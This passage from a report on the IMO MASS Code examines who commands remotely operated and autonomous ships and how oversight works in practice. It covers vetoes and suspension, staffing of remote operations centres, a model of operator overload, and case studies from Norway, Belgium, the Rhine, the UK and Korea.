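Then the delay exceeds the limit, and the software begins its fallback response of holding position. Bakker would rather use what remains of the link to move further from the fairway. On the reading given above, he is probably allowed to override the software, but a flag State could disagree. If the link fails completely, the software controls the ship regardless of the rules. It also cannot take account of the traffic service's instruction unless somebody entered it as a limit while the link was working. If the ship then drifts into the fairway, Bakker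 is still the responsible master, and the most useful thing he can do is telephone the station.

The link returns within minutes. Recovery should follow the predefined fallback response, so Bakker cannot resume just because the situation looks clear. Because the Code does not say who declares the recovery complete, the Company must name that person.

### Limits, vetoes and suspension

A Company's safety board or a flag State office could supervise Bakker in ways Dahl did not try. It could set limits before the voyage, veto his decisions as he makes them, or suspend operations afterwards.

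Limits set in advance are the quickest to apply, because nobody has to convene during the emergency. A flag State can attach conditions to its approval, and the ROC's record should list all restrictions on the centre. Responsibility also stays fairly clear, because the board answers for the limits and the master for decisions within them. Limits guard against foreseen errors, such as sailing in too much wind, but do little about unforeseen combinations of circumstances. A badly chosen limit also applies on every voyage until somebody changes it.

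A real-time veto might give more protection against one person's mistake, but to use it well, the board would need the same picture of the traffic as the master and someone awake to monitor it. A private board also could not lawfully veto a decision that the master considers necessary for safety. A veto would make responsibility less clear as well, because refusing a turn is a decision to hold the course. If the board vetoes a turn to port and the ship hits a barge, the master was in command, but the board had decided the ship's course.

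Suspension does not overrule the master's decisions, but it can stop them from being repeated. Under the ISM Code, if there is evidence of major failures to comply, the flag State withdraws the Company's Document of Compliance, its licence to operate, along with all the safety management certificates that depend on it. Because this can stop a whole fleet, officials may hesitate to do it over one ship. The MASS Code allows a narrower response. A flag State can withdraw a remote operations centre's certificate for one ship, then review the effect on the ship's own certificate and on the other certificates it has issued to that centre. A Company can act sooner by stopping new voyages while it investigates. Suspension comes too late to prevent the first accident, and a ship already at sea still needs somebody to bring it in.

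Two-person rules in other fields suggest where a veto might work. The US Air Force requires two officers to act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile. If either refuses, there is no launch, which is the safe outcome. An airliner has two pilots but one commander. The second pilot watches and challenges the captain, and can take over if the captain collapses, but the captain does not need the second pilot's agreement for every turn. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the flight deck and crashed the aircraft in 2015, Europe's aviation regulator recommended keeping two people there at all times. A year later it let airlines decide whether to do so based on their own risk assessments.

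Steering a ship in traffic is more like flying a plane than launching a missile, so a second person should be able to challenge the master's decisions but not veto them. Requiring two people to agree suits slower decisions where refusal leaves the ship safe, such as whether to depart with a known defect, update software, or reconnect a ROC after an intrusion. One person should be able to disconnect the ROC, however, because delay helps the intruder.

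### A written map of decisions

*The MASS Code* (Ramidi, 2026), an opinion article by a practitioner in ship operations and risk management, proposes that companies write a "decision-responsibility map" for every critical function. The map would name who may alter the voyage plan, override the automation, declare that communications have failed, and let the ship carry on in a degraded mode. Pilots, traffic services, ports and emergency responders should be able to understand it. Otherwise, Ramidi warns, an accident investigation may turn into a dispute over contract wording and the boundaries between systems.

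Companies' concept of operations already contains much of this material, as does a separate summary that divides tasks between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. The ISM Code covers authority among people. But a master in dispute with a fleet manager would have to read all three and might still not find out whose decision prevails. Da Luz also argues for clear lines of authority among the master, remote operators, people on board, the Company and the ROC.

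A map for Bakker's ship might look like this. The entries are one possible set of answers, and several go beyond the Code.

| Decision | Who decides | Who may stop it | If nobody can decide in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the voyage plan for safety | Master | Traffic service in its waters, subject to the master's safety reasons | Software keeps to the last approved plan or enters a fallback state |
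| Override the navigation software | Remote operator on watch | Master | Software continues within its limits |
| Declare a communications emergency | Remote operator on watch | Nobody; the master decides when it ends | Ship enters a fallback state at the preset limit |
| Continue in a degraded state | Master, within the operational envelope | Company, if stopping is safe in the master's judgement | Ship enters a fallback state |
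| Cancel a fallback state | Master | Nobody during the watch; the Company reviews it afterwards | Ship stays in the fallback state |
| Isolate a compromised ROC | Duty security officer outside that ROC | Nobody inside that ROC | Automatic detection triggers the isolation |
| Reconnect that ROC | Security officer and master together | Either of them | ROC stays isolated |
| Replace the master during a watch | One named director of the Company | Relief master, by declining to accept | First master stays in command |

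The last column probably matters most, because the person named in the second column may be asleep, disconnected or locked out. Ramidi does not test such a map, and a Company could write one that looks clear but fails the first time something goes wrong. Drills would expose some of the faults, especially if the fleet manager takes part and tries to impose his own decisions.

The Company and the ROC company should sign the same version of the map, and no charter should contradict it. Although the map cannot bind a coastal State, it can list one telephone number for the traffic officer to reach the master.

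## Who should staff a remote operations centre, and how many ships can they watch?

The Code does not list the staff a ROC needs or set a maximum number of ships per operator. IMO asks for "sufficient and relevant qualified personnel", and each flag State administration decides what that means for its own ships. Researchers once assumed that one operator could watch six ships, but later experiments give that number little support.

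### The watch team

Who staffs the team depends on which functions the Company has moved ashore. A ship with a crew on the bridge and a remotely run engine room needs an engineer at the ROC but no navigator. An uncrewed ship on passage needs someone ashore for every function that software cannot safely perform and supervise by itself.

When nobody is on board, the master can be part of the team ashore, but need not sit at a control station.

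A remote operator keeps the navigational watch, following the traffic and weather, checking what the software is about to do and taking over when necessary. Under the Code, this operator should "always be able and prepared" to take over from an automated function. Most of the argument about how many ships one operator can watch concerns this job, because a close encounter with another ship can develop within minutes.

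An engineer ashore reads temperatures, pressures and vibration from sensors, but cannot walk through the engine room and notice an odd smell or a small leak. Ramidi therefore wants owners to set thresholds for when a defect detected by sensors requires slowing down, diverting or sending technicians. One engineer can probably cover more ships than one navigator, since many machinery faults develop slowly and many conventional ships already leave the engine room unattended at night with an engineer on call. A blackout in a narrow channel is an exception.

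Someone has to answer other ships and traffic services on the ship's radio, and someone has to monitor the quality of the link between ship and shore. The navigator can do both on a quiet crossing, but with three ships in three traffic service areas, would have to follow three radio channels at once.

A remote operations centre needs a cyber security specialist who can tell an intrusion from an ordinary fault. The specialist can be on call, provided a hacked centre can be isolated before they arrive. Remote operators should still take part in security drills, since they may be the first to notice that a ship's reported position looks wrong.

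A remote operations centre needs relief and emergency staff, but they are the easiest to leave out of a budget because they have little to do on most days. *Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes an early design for a shore control centre from MUNIN, an EU-funded project on uncrewed ships that ran from 2012 to 2015. Each operator would watch six ships, while a supervisor moved work between operators, an engineer handled technical faults and a master held legal responsibility. If a ship needed precise manual steering, its operator and the master would go to a separate room to steer it. Someone else would then have to watch the operator's other five ships, so the plan worked only if the supervisor had an operator to spare.

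### How the Code sets the size of the team

Staffing starts from the task allocation summary, which divides the ship's tasks between people and systems. Under the Code's first annex, the summary should allow the flag State to evaluate the operators' expected workload and their "cognitive support", presumably displays and decision aids.

The flag State uses this summary when it issues the minimum safe manning documents. The ship should have one, and the ROC should have one for each ship it operates. The documents should define each role and specify whether a person on board or a remote operator fills it. When the flag State sets staffing numbers, it should consider degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as routine running, and allow for fatigue and hours of rest.

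Documents written for individual ships don't settle how many operators a centre needs in total. If two ships' documents each require one navigational operator on watch, the centre needs two operators unless the same person can fill both posts. This should be settled in the overall watchkeeping plan, which IMO calls the MASS ROC Master Plan ("Master" here doesn't refer to the ship's master). Every flag State concerned should approve the plan, so adding a ship can reopen the arrangements for ships already at the centre. IMO gives the example of a flag State that has approved operators to control one ship and may need to review its assumptions when a second ship joins the same centre.

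The adopted MASS Code addresses operator overload only through general provisions on human-centred design and on keeping the number of alerts down. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), the draft that the shipmasters' and seafarers' bodies co-sponsored, was more direct and included a provision against overburdening remote operators with too many systems and interfaces.

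Companies have a strong reason to want each operator to watch several ships, because moving the watch ashore at one ship per operator saves few navigators, if any. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and five or more after allowing for leave, sickness and training. A conventional cargo ship often has two or three mates keeping the navigational watch, and the Company employs perhaps twice that number to cover their leave.

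Longer shifts would reduce the number of operators needed, but rest rules limit shift length. The STCW Convention generally requires watchkeepers to have at least ten hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days. Under the Code, flag States should take these limits into account for remote operators too. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed at its 109th session that other questions about remote operators' working conditions are for the International Labour Organization.

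MacKinnon and colleagues suggested avoiding night work by passing the ship along a chain of centres around the world, with each centre taking over during its own daylight hours. Under the Code, a ship passed between three centres should have three ROC certificates and three sets of staff fully familiar with it.

### Keeping a lookout from ashore

Existing law was written for watches kept on board. STCW places the officer in charge of a navigational watch on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. IMO reused this phrase in the Code, under which a flag State may consider a ROC to be directly associated with the bridge, or to be part of the machinery space, so that the watchkeeping rules can apply to remote operators. Because the provision is optional, two flag States with ships operated from the same centre could decide differently.

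Rule 5 of the collision regulations (COLREG) requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight and hearing, and by all other available means that suit the conditions, so as to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. The rule does not expressly require the lookout to be on board. A flag State could therefore accept cameras and microphones that relay the view and the fog signals to an operator, although it is still open to argument whether a camera picture counts as "sight".

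How many ships one operator may watch depends partly on whether the operator or the software is the lookout. Under the STCW Code, a lookout must be able to give the task full attention and may have no other duties that could interfere with it. If the remote operator is the lookout, watching a second ship looks very much like an interfering duty. If the software is the lookout and the operator supervises it, one person can more easily be responsible for several ships, but compliance with rule 5 then depends on the sensors and the software that interprets them. A flag State that approves a plan for one operator and six ships has in effect accepted the software as the lookout, and it would be better to put that in writing.

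### Seafarers or a separate profession?

People disagree about whether a remote operator should first be a ship's officer. Under STCW, a first certificate as officer of the watch normally requires at least 12 months of approved service at sea within a training programme, or 36 months without one. IMO had to decide how much of this to require of operators ashore, whom STCW does not cover.

One argument for sea time is that an operator ashore cannot feel the ship roll or hear the engine labour, and someone who has stood a watch in a gale is more likely to understand what the numbers on a screen mean for the ship. In the MUNIN tests, participants drew on their experience at sea to decide which of several alerts to deal with first. Germany and its co-sponsors wanted remote operators who keep a watch to hold STCW qualifications "as if they were seafarers serving on board", plus training in remote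 operations.

But much of the work is new to ship's officers. Ramidi writes that a remote operator "is not simply a deck officer working ashore", because the job also requires systems monitoring, awareness of cyber threats and an understanding of where the automation stops being reliable. Experience at sea also does not automatically transfer to a control room. MUNIN's test of precise remote manoeuvring failed, and the researchers mainly blamed limited software and the operators' unfamiliarity with how the simulated ship handled.

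*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) compared how gamers and navigators intervened in simulated emergencies. Both groups had useful skills, and neither did better than the other. This is evidence that people without a seagoing background can learn to take over a ship in a simulator. But the test consisted of two short interventions and did not cover planning a voyage, diagnosing an engine fault or directing a rescue, so it is a weak argument for abolishing the sea-time requirement, especially for masters.

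The Code treats the STCW standard as a minimum for remote operators, who should also complete training in remote operations, pass an evaluation, and familiarize themselves with each ship assigned to them. The adopted text omits the phrase about seafarers serving on board, which leaves some room for interpretation. A strict flag State will require the ordinary certificate, including sea time, while a more flexible one might accept a shore-based qualification it considers equivalent.

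IMO has made it easier for officers working ashore to keep their certificates. Officers normally have to renew them every five years, usually by showing recent service at sea, but a flag State may now count experience of remote operation instead. The Code has no matching provision for a first certificate, so new officers usually still start on a ship. That works while most ships have crews, but if uncrewed ships became common, future remote operators would have fewer berths in which to earn their sea time.

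*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes two efforts to define the job more closely. The first is a DNV standard that lists the skills remote operators need in communication, navigation, machinery and cargo, with a recommended practice for certifying them. The second is a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency that worked through the tasks for a small container ship, a ferry and a bulk carrier. It built on the STCW skills and led to a basic and an advanced curriculum. Both efforts could feed into IMO's comprehensive review of the STCW Convention, which began several years ago and is the natural place to create an international certificate for remote operators. Until governments agree on one, a flag State may not accept an operator whom another flag State accepts.

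### How many ships can one operator watch?

The figure of six ships per operator comes from MUNIN, where it was a hypothesis. The designers put 145 items of information about each ship into nine groups. Each group had a flag that was green for normal, yellow for something to check and red for something critical. The operator cycled through a dashboard of these flags for each of six ships.

The first two rounds of tests, in September 2014 and February 2015, dealt with one event on one ship at a time. A third round, in May 2015, was meant to put the operator under pressure. One or two of the six ships raised several alerts at once, while radio calls and similar tasks served as distractions. Participants generally coped but said they had to concentrate hard. MacKinnon and colleagues still called the result for two simultaneous events "inconclusive", because they had analysed only limited data,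 and warned that more complex events might overload an operator. They concluded that the tests gave no reason to reject the six-ship hypothesis, but this does not show that six ships are safe.

Later accounts added a schedule to the hypothesis. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), the "six-ships concept" applies to open sea with little traffic, where the operator spends about ten minutes on each ship and inspects every ship once an hour. This schedule leaves no spare time, so a single long radio call delays every later inspection, and nobody ashore is looking closely at any given ship for about fifty minutes of each hour. The review also finds that effectively monitoring even one uncrewed ship is difficult with current displays.

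The experiment with gamers and navigators also compared one ship with three. Veitch and colleagues varied five things among their 32 participants: background, time spent monitoring beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), number of ships, time available to act (20 or 60 seconds) and whether they had a decision aid. Each participant dealt with one event that the automation detected and one that they had to notice themselves. Performance was worse with three ships than with one, with less time to act, and without the decision aid. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, this is better evidence than MUNIN's, but it doesn't show how much worse performance would be with six ships. The sample was also small: if the groups were equal in size, only about eight people faced three ships without a decision aid.

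One argument for giving an operator more than one ship is that watching a single quiet ship is boring, and bored people stop paying attention. In the same experiment, monitoring time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. But thirty minutes is a short watch, and boredom may affect performance more after six hours.

Operators watching several ships can also confuse them. Man and Persson describe "carryover effects", in which an operator attributes information about one ship to another. For example, an operator might believe the ferry ahead has agreed to give way when the agreement involved a different ship. Under the Code, stations that show alerts for several ships should be able to group them by ship and pass one ship's alerts to another station. This offers some protection, but memories and radio conversations are harder to sort by ship.

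Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) report in *Foundation models on the bridge* that most centres assign one operator to one ship. They knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several ships in realistic conditions. They are developing software, partly to make such supervision possible, that would pick a cautious manoeuvre while the operator catches up, but their own trials used a single vessel. For now, a flag State that approves a higher ratio has to rely mainly on the Company's own tests.

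### Why average workload is the wrong basis

In an invented example, suppose Bakker supervises six uncrewed ships from a remote operations centre, and each needs his full attention for five minutes in the hour, independently of the others. On average, the ships keep him busy half the time, so he looks underemployed.

Safety depends on how often two or more ships need the operator at once. If each of three ships needs him one-twelfth of the time, the chance that none needs him at a given moment is (11/12)³, or 77.0%, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 1/12 × (11/12)², or 21.0%. At least two ships need him together the remaining 2.0% of the time, which is about 14 minutes in a twelve-hour watch. For *n* ships that each need attention a share *p* of the time, this overlap is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. With six ships it is 8.3%, or about an hour per watch, so doubling the number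 of ships roughly quadruples the overlap.

Suppose bad weather means each ship needs attention a quarter of the time. With six ships, two or more would need Bakker's attention at the same time 46.6% of the time. The table shows how often a centre would have more ships needing attention than operators.

| Conditions | Ships | One operator | Two operators | Three operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (one-twelfth each) | 3 | 2.0% | under 0.1% | 0% |
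| Calm (one-twelfth each) | 6 | 8.3% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| Bad weather (one quarter each) | 3 | 15.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Bad weather (one quarter each) | 6 | 46.6% | 16.9% | 3.8% |

Staffing for the average workload would be a serious mistake. In calm weather, each ship needs an operator one-twelfth of the time, so twelve ships need one full-time operator on average. But if Bakker watched all twelve, two or more would need him at once 26% of the time. In bad weather, six ships need 1.5 operators on average, and even with two operators, at least one ship would be waiting a sixth of the time.

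Averaging over a year hides the problem further. Suppose the weather is bad for a tenth of the year and calm enough otherwise that each ship's yearly average is still one-twelfth. With one operator and six ships, overlaps then take up 9.4% of the year, not much more than before, but about half of that time falls during the bad weather.

Overlapping requests need not cause an accident, because many can wait a few minutes and a ship can enter a fallback state without waiting for Bakker. But the model leaves out factors that would make matters worse. Switching between ships takes time, and a real emergency can occupy an operator for hours. Most importantly, several ships can need help at once for the same reason. One storm can reach all six, a satellite failure can cut several links together, and sister ships may run software with the same fault. IMO appears to have considered such cases, since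 it says an abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm.

Ramidi argues that staffing models should be based on "credible worst-case demand, not average workload". For example, six ships could need one operator in settled weather on the open sea, and three operators when the forecast passes a set threshold or several of the ships approach port together. The extra operators should already know the ships. A forecast leaves time to call them in, but equipment can fail without warning, so at least one relief operator has to be in the building. The flag State can write these staffing limits into the remote operations centre's record, which has space for restrictions based on the "human element" and the number of control stations.

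The Company and the flag State still have to decide which worst cases are credible. A fire on one ship while the other five need routine attention is clearly credible, and the roster should cover it. A fire in the ROC would affect all six ships, so the Company also needs fallback states and a second centre with its own staff.

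## How have shipping companies and States arranged oversight so far?

By mid-2026, most of the larger ships and barges connected to a shore centre still had a master and crew on board. The clearest exceptions were small uncrewed craft such as the Reach Remote survey vessels, which people control from shore.

None of these vessels depends on the MASS Code for permission to operate. The Code covers cargo ships over 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, according to *MASS Code*, an article from IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers and scientists. The vessels now in service are too small, or work on short domestic routes or inland waterways. They run under national rules, permits and exemptions, so most practical experience so far comes from outside the Code's main scope.

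### Three Norwegian ships with an engineer ashore

The electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* carries fertilizer from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, in southern Norway. Two other electric ships, *Marit* and *Therese*, carry goods across the Oslofjord for the grocery retailer ASKO. All three are connected to a remote operations centre in Horten run by Massterly, a joint venture between the shipping group Wilhelmsen and Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the ships' automation.

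Massterly has been the responsible operator of the ships since early 2024, according to *A recognition of a long collaboration* in the Norwegian shipping magazine Skipsrevyen. Massterly therefore runs both the ships and the ROC, which avoids having two companies instruct one master. But the supplier whose technology Massterly oversees is also one of its owners.

The owners once expected the crew to be gone by now. When the technology group Kongsberg announced the *Yara Birkeland* in 2017, it planned remote operation in 2019 and fully autonomous operation from 2020. In 2021 Kongsberg promised a two-year test period, after which the ship would be certified as autonomous. Aasen reports in a feature for Kongsberg that the ship has carried containers since April 2022. It and the two ASKO ships started with five or six people on board. By 2024 Massterly had reduced that to three and hoped to reach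 two within the year. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that *Marit* still had two people aboard in June 2026 while awaiting final approval.

So far only the chief engineer's job has moved ashore. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly received approval to run one ship's machinery from shore in July 2025 and two ships per operator in October, then began a trial with three in February 2026. SINTEF reported that by June one chief engineer in the ROC was overseeing all three ships, but did not specify whether this was still a trial.

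The engineer can monitor and control the power management system, the ballast water system and the deck machinery from a desk in Horten. In the tests Kongsberg Maritime planned, the engineer would have a combined view of the three ships and switch to a "high attention mode" when one of them needed help. The master and navigator would stay on board and keep in touch by radio and video.

Workboat365 calls the man who worked the first three-ship shift a technician, while SINTEF and Kongsberg refer to a chief engineer. The titles may describe the same job, but a flag State would want to know which certificate the person doing it holds.

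This is good evidence that one engineer can look after the machinery of three small electric ships on short routes, but weaker evidence about uncrewed ships, because the engineer could still call somebody on board. The technician told Workboat365 that good tools help, but "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". Machinery is also the easiest function to move ashore. DNV's head of digital ship systems pointed out that engineering on board is already automated in many ways.

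The master remains on board all three ships. Massterly and its partners want to move the navigator ashore next, and then the master. In late May 2026, an EU project called SEAMLESS demonstrated fleet management on the Oslofjord. Operators normally see only the most important information about each ship, and see more when a ship has a problem. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes responsibility for some of them. This is a sensible arrangement if the second crew is free and already knows the ships. SINTEF, which coordinated the demonstration, considers it proof that managing several ships as one fleet is feasible, but a demonstration for customers and regulators is a much easier test than a winter of ordinary service.

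It is less clear how much the software may do alone. Many systems used on arrival and departure are automated, and the crew can take control if necessary. SINTEF and Skipsrevyen do not state whether the software may alter course for another ship without human approval.

Norway has allowed these changes one function at a time. A presentation by Bua (2023) sorts the exemptions by whether a function moves from manual to automatic or from ship to ROC. In a circular, the Norwegian Maritime Authority (2020) gave the legal basis as section 15 of the Ship Safety Act, which requires safe manning and a sufficient watch. For new designs, the Authority said it would start from IMO's guidelines on equivalent solutions, MSC.1/Circ.1455, which let a ship depart from a detailed rule if its owner shows that the alternative is as safe. Bua also listed questions still unsettled in Norway in 2023, including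 how many ships one control room team should handle. The step from one ship to two and then three partly answers that question for engineers, but there is still no such answer for navigators.

### Reach Remote, with nobody on board

The Norwegian company Reach Subsea owns Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed 24-metre vessel that surveys gas fields and inspects pipelines off Norway. It carries an underwater vehicle (ROV), which a pilot also operates remotely.

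From April 2025, a support vessel accompanied Reach Remote 1 so that people could observe the operation directly. According to Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025), the Norwegian Maritime Authority gave temporary permission in October to work without the support vessel. Reach Remote 1 left alone for the Ormen Lange gas field on 11 October. In February 2026, the Authority replaced the temporary permission with a Cargo Ship Trading Certificate, which covers commercial operations in European waters, according to Reach Subsea's *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026). The same announcement describes a contract to inspect about 3,500 kilometres of pipeline, partly with a conventionally crewed vessel. In March, Reach Subsea (2026) announced two more jobs for the energy company Equinor.

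The master of the Reach vessels works ashore. Massterly hired their first captain and engineer in 2023 and trained staff in a simulator. Kongsberg Maritime's *Reach Remote 1 Named ‘Ship of the Year 2024’ at SMM* describes a plan for Massterly to control the vessel from Horten while Reach Subsea's staff operate the ROV from another centre. The two teams depend on each other because the vessel has to hold its position while the ROV works beneath it. Massterly told Skipsrevyen that it had to develop routines for this. Those routines should settle what happens when the ROV pilot wants more time but the captain wants to leave because of the weather.

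Kongsberg Maritime also announced that one captain would be able to control several of these vessels at once. Reach Subsea does not mention anyone doing so in its certification announcements. There has probably been little opportunity, because the second vessel went to Australia, which has its own ROC. Reach Remote 3 and 4 are on order and would provide more opportunity.

The United Kingdom's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) calls Reach Remote 1 "fully autonomous", while Reach Subsea's chief operating officer describes "remotely controlled unmanned operations". Reach Subsea's description is probably more accurate, because Kongsberg Maritime said before the vessel entered service that it would introduce more remote and autonomous functions gradually. The difference affects whether a remote operator or the software is the lookout.

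Reach Subsea's chief operating officer also claimed that the vessel had shown safety and situational awareness equal to or better than crewed vessels, and that the October permit validated this. The permit shows that the Norwegian Maritime Authority accepted the company's evidence, after what Kongsberg Maritime describes as extensive reporting and risk assessments, but not how many accidents or near misses the vessel would have over several years. Despite these preparations, seagulls unexpectedly nested on the satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted the connection, and nobody was on board to move them.

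Two other States have since accepted the vessels, in different ways. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) accepted Norway's certification of Reach Remote 1, according to its *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). Norway had used MSC.1/Circ.1455, which closely matched the MCA's own guidance, and DNV had surveyed the vessel. This avoided a second set of checks, so the British approval adds little independent evidence that the vessel is safe.

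Australia handled more of the oversight itself. Reach Remote 2 moved to the Australian register, and the Australian Maritime Safety Authority approved the company's procedures and issued a certificate of survey covering both the vessel and the Australian ROC, according to Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters*. The vessel has since completed a 26-day remote operation. Because one regulator oversees both the vessel and the ROC, it can inspect either and stop the operation without another government's help.

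That is harder when a ship's ROC is outside its flag State. Norway, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and France signed an agreement in 2024 to exchange information on uncrewed and autonomous ships. To support that work, Norway commissioned a legal study on who has jurisdiction over a foreign ROC, introduced in the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Study on jurisdiction for Remote Operation Centres*. The Authority has not yet decided whether to adopt the study's findings. A clear answer would help Reach Subsea, which hopes eventually to operate worldwide from regional centres.

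### Barges with one skipper ashore and another on board

Seafar, a company in Antwerp, equips inland vessels with cameras and sensors so that a skipper can steer them from an office. *Scaling Remote Operations in Inland Shipping* (Kia, 2026) gives the company's own figures of more than 25,000 hours of operation and more than 55 equipped vessels. Operators were still navigating barges from the office in July 2026, when a German state minister watched them work (Schifffahrt und Technik, 2026).

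A vessel equipped for remote control may still carry a crew. The *Novandi 2*, which uses Seafar's technology in Wallonia, has a remote captain but keeps a helmsman and crew on board, according to The Brussels Times' *Self-piloted cargo ship navigates for the first time in Wallonia*. The owner hopes that eight-hour shifts in an office will attract captains who no longer want to live on a barge.

On the Rhine, the person on board outranks the person ashore. In December 2025 the river's regulator, the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine (CCNR), recommended exemptions for six vessels and convoys, so that an operator in a ROC could control them at certain times and on certain stretches while a minimum crew remained on duty. National authorities decide whether to grant the exemptions. In June 2026 the CCNR made two more recommendations, its first for remotely operated vessels carrying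 dangerous goods. A full crew stays on board, and the boatmaster "remains in full charge and can take over control at any time".

The operator ashore therefore controls the vessel but does not command it. This arrangement protects against a lost connection much better than Reach Remote's does, because somebody qualified is already on board. However, it saves no labour while the full crew has to be there. The protection also depends on keeping the boatmaster alert, because someone who has done little for hours may not be ready when the picture ashore freezes.

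Flanders has gone a little further. Its waterway authority, De Vlaamse Waterweg, gave HGK Shipping a one-year permit to operate the chemical tanker *Walcheren* remotely with a smaller crew on waterways east of Antwerp. Transport Journal (2026) reports that one shipmaster and one sailor may replace the usual two shipmasters, while Workboat365's *HGK Shipping’s First Remote Operation of a Hazardous Goods Vessel* mentions only one specially trained crew member. Workboat365 may have left out the sailor. But if the tanker sails with one person, nobody on board can help when that person falls ill, and the operator ashore becomes much more important.

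The permit had just been granted in early January 2026, so it should come up for renewal around the end of the year. A time limit is a simple form of oversight, because the authority can end the trial by letting the permit expire. With an open-ended permit, officials have to find a reason to withdraw it and defend that reason against the company.

It is hard to establish how many barges one operator handles. A centre in Duisburg opened with three desks for operators and a traffic controller as their senior contact, according to Maritime Professional's *Germany Opens Remote-Controlled Center for Inland Shipping*. If each operator steers one vessel, the centre could control up to three at once, but the number of desks does not prove that ratio. Seafar's total of 55 vessels does not establish a ratio either, since nothing suggests that all of them are under remote control at once.

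Regulators are also preparing for barges with fewer people on board. A Belgian decree notified to the European Commission defines an "equivalent level of safety" as at least the safety of a conventional vessel of the same type with a full crew. In the Netherlands, the national waterway agency commissioned the research institute MARIN to study the risks of remote navigation with nobody in the wheelhouse. The Rhine pilot projects do not leave the wheelhouse empty, so the agency will learn little from them about those risks.

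### Small uncrewed craft in Britain

The UK has the most explicit rules on command from shore. They apply to remotely operated craft certified under the third edition of the Workboat Code, the UK's safety code for small commercial vessels. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* (2024) explains who may operate these craft.

Each craft has one master at a time. The master must be physically present at a ROC, which may be on land or on a crewed vessel, and must be readily available to take control. At the end of the shift, the master formally hands over command to the next one. This makes clear who is in command when a master goes home for the night, which the MASS Code leaves unclear. The owner should arrange overlapping watches so that each handover is complete.

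The master keeps the usual overriding authority. The MCA also counts the master as a remote operator, so the master needs remote operator training. If the master is steering, the owner should provide enough qualified people to help with navigation, engineering and administration.

Under MGN 703, the craft should enter a safe state when too few people are available and stay in it until the minimum staff is back. This resembles the MASS Code's fallback state but is expressly tied to staffing. So if a relief operator does not arrive and the minimum cannot be met, the operation should stop. The master should also keep reviewing whether the minimum is enough and raise it when conditions get worse.

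MGN 703 sets no maximum number of craft per person. The owner has to provide enough operators and prevent excessive workloads, so the owner makes much the same judgement that the Code leaves to the flag State. These rules don't show how closely operators follow them in practice.

The Workboat Code has influenced designs beyond Britain. The Royal Institution of Naval Architects reports that Reach Subsea and Kongsberg kept Reach Remote 1 just under 24 metres long to meet the code's requirements. In the end, the vessel entered British waters on the basis of its Norwegian certificate.

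### An empty bridge with the crew still on board

A different proposal would keep the crew aboard but let them leave the bridge. In June 2026, the Korean company Avikus, its parent HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and the classification society ABS started a study of a "conditional unmanned bridge". The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes the test case, an ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tonnes that spends much of its time in the open ocean.

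The partners have announced a study, not a voyage with an empty bridge. Polaris will use the ship's operating data to work out when the bridge could be empty, given how quickly the crew can respond. Avikus will write the technical requirements, and ABS will assess the concept's safety and compare it with the MASS Code.

Under the Code, the master would stay on board because the crew would. But the software would do more alone than in the arrangements described above, because it would navigate a very large ship with nobody keeping watch on the bridge. The officer on call might be asleep or eating. The study therefore has to establish whether the software can give enough warning for an officer to reach the bridge and understand the traffic. Light traffic helps, but the ship may still meet a small fishing boat that shows up poorly on radar.

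Avikus expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code. Avikus is a supplier, but its forecast is plausible because the ship keeps its cabins, engineers and master, so the owner avoids many of the problems of rescue and repair on an uncrewed ship. It would also provide experience of applying the Code to a large cargo ship on international voyages, which the vessels now in service cannot provide.

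### How the arrangements compare

The table describes oversight arrangements in 2026. Some entries on suspension are inferred from who issued the permit, since an authority that grants permission can normally withdraw it.

| Question | *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese* | Reach Remote 1 and 2 | Barges in Flanders and on the Rhine | British uncrewed workboats | Polaris ore carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
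| Status | In service; navigator and master have not moved ashore | In service without crew | In service and in pilot projects | Rules in place | Study only |
| Who holds command? | Master on board | Master ashore | Boatmaster on board in the 2026 Rhine pilots | Master at a ROC | Master on board |
| Who is aboard? | Two people on *Marit* in June 2026 | Nobody | Full or minimum crew on the Rhine; one or two people on *Walcheren* | Nobody | Crew, but at times nobody on the bridge |
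| Who sits ashore? | Chief engineer | Master and ROV pilots | Remote skipper | Master and remote operators | Unclear |
| Ships per person ashore | Three per engineer | Unclear; several per master announced | Unclear | No fixed limit | Unclear |
| What may software do alone? | Parts of arrival and departure; other limits unclear | Unclear; apparently little | Unclear | Depends on the craft | Open-ocean navigation, if the study succeeds |
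| Who can suspend operations? | Norwegian Maritime Authority | Norwegian or Australian authority; MCA in British waters | Flemish authority or national authorities on the Rhine | MCA; craft also stops if understaffed | Undecided |
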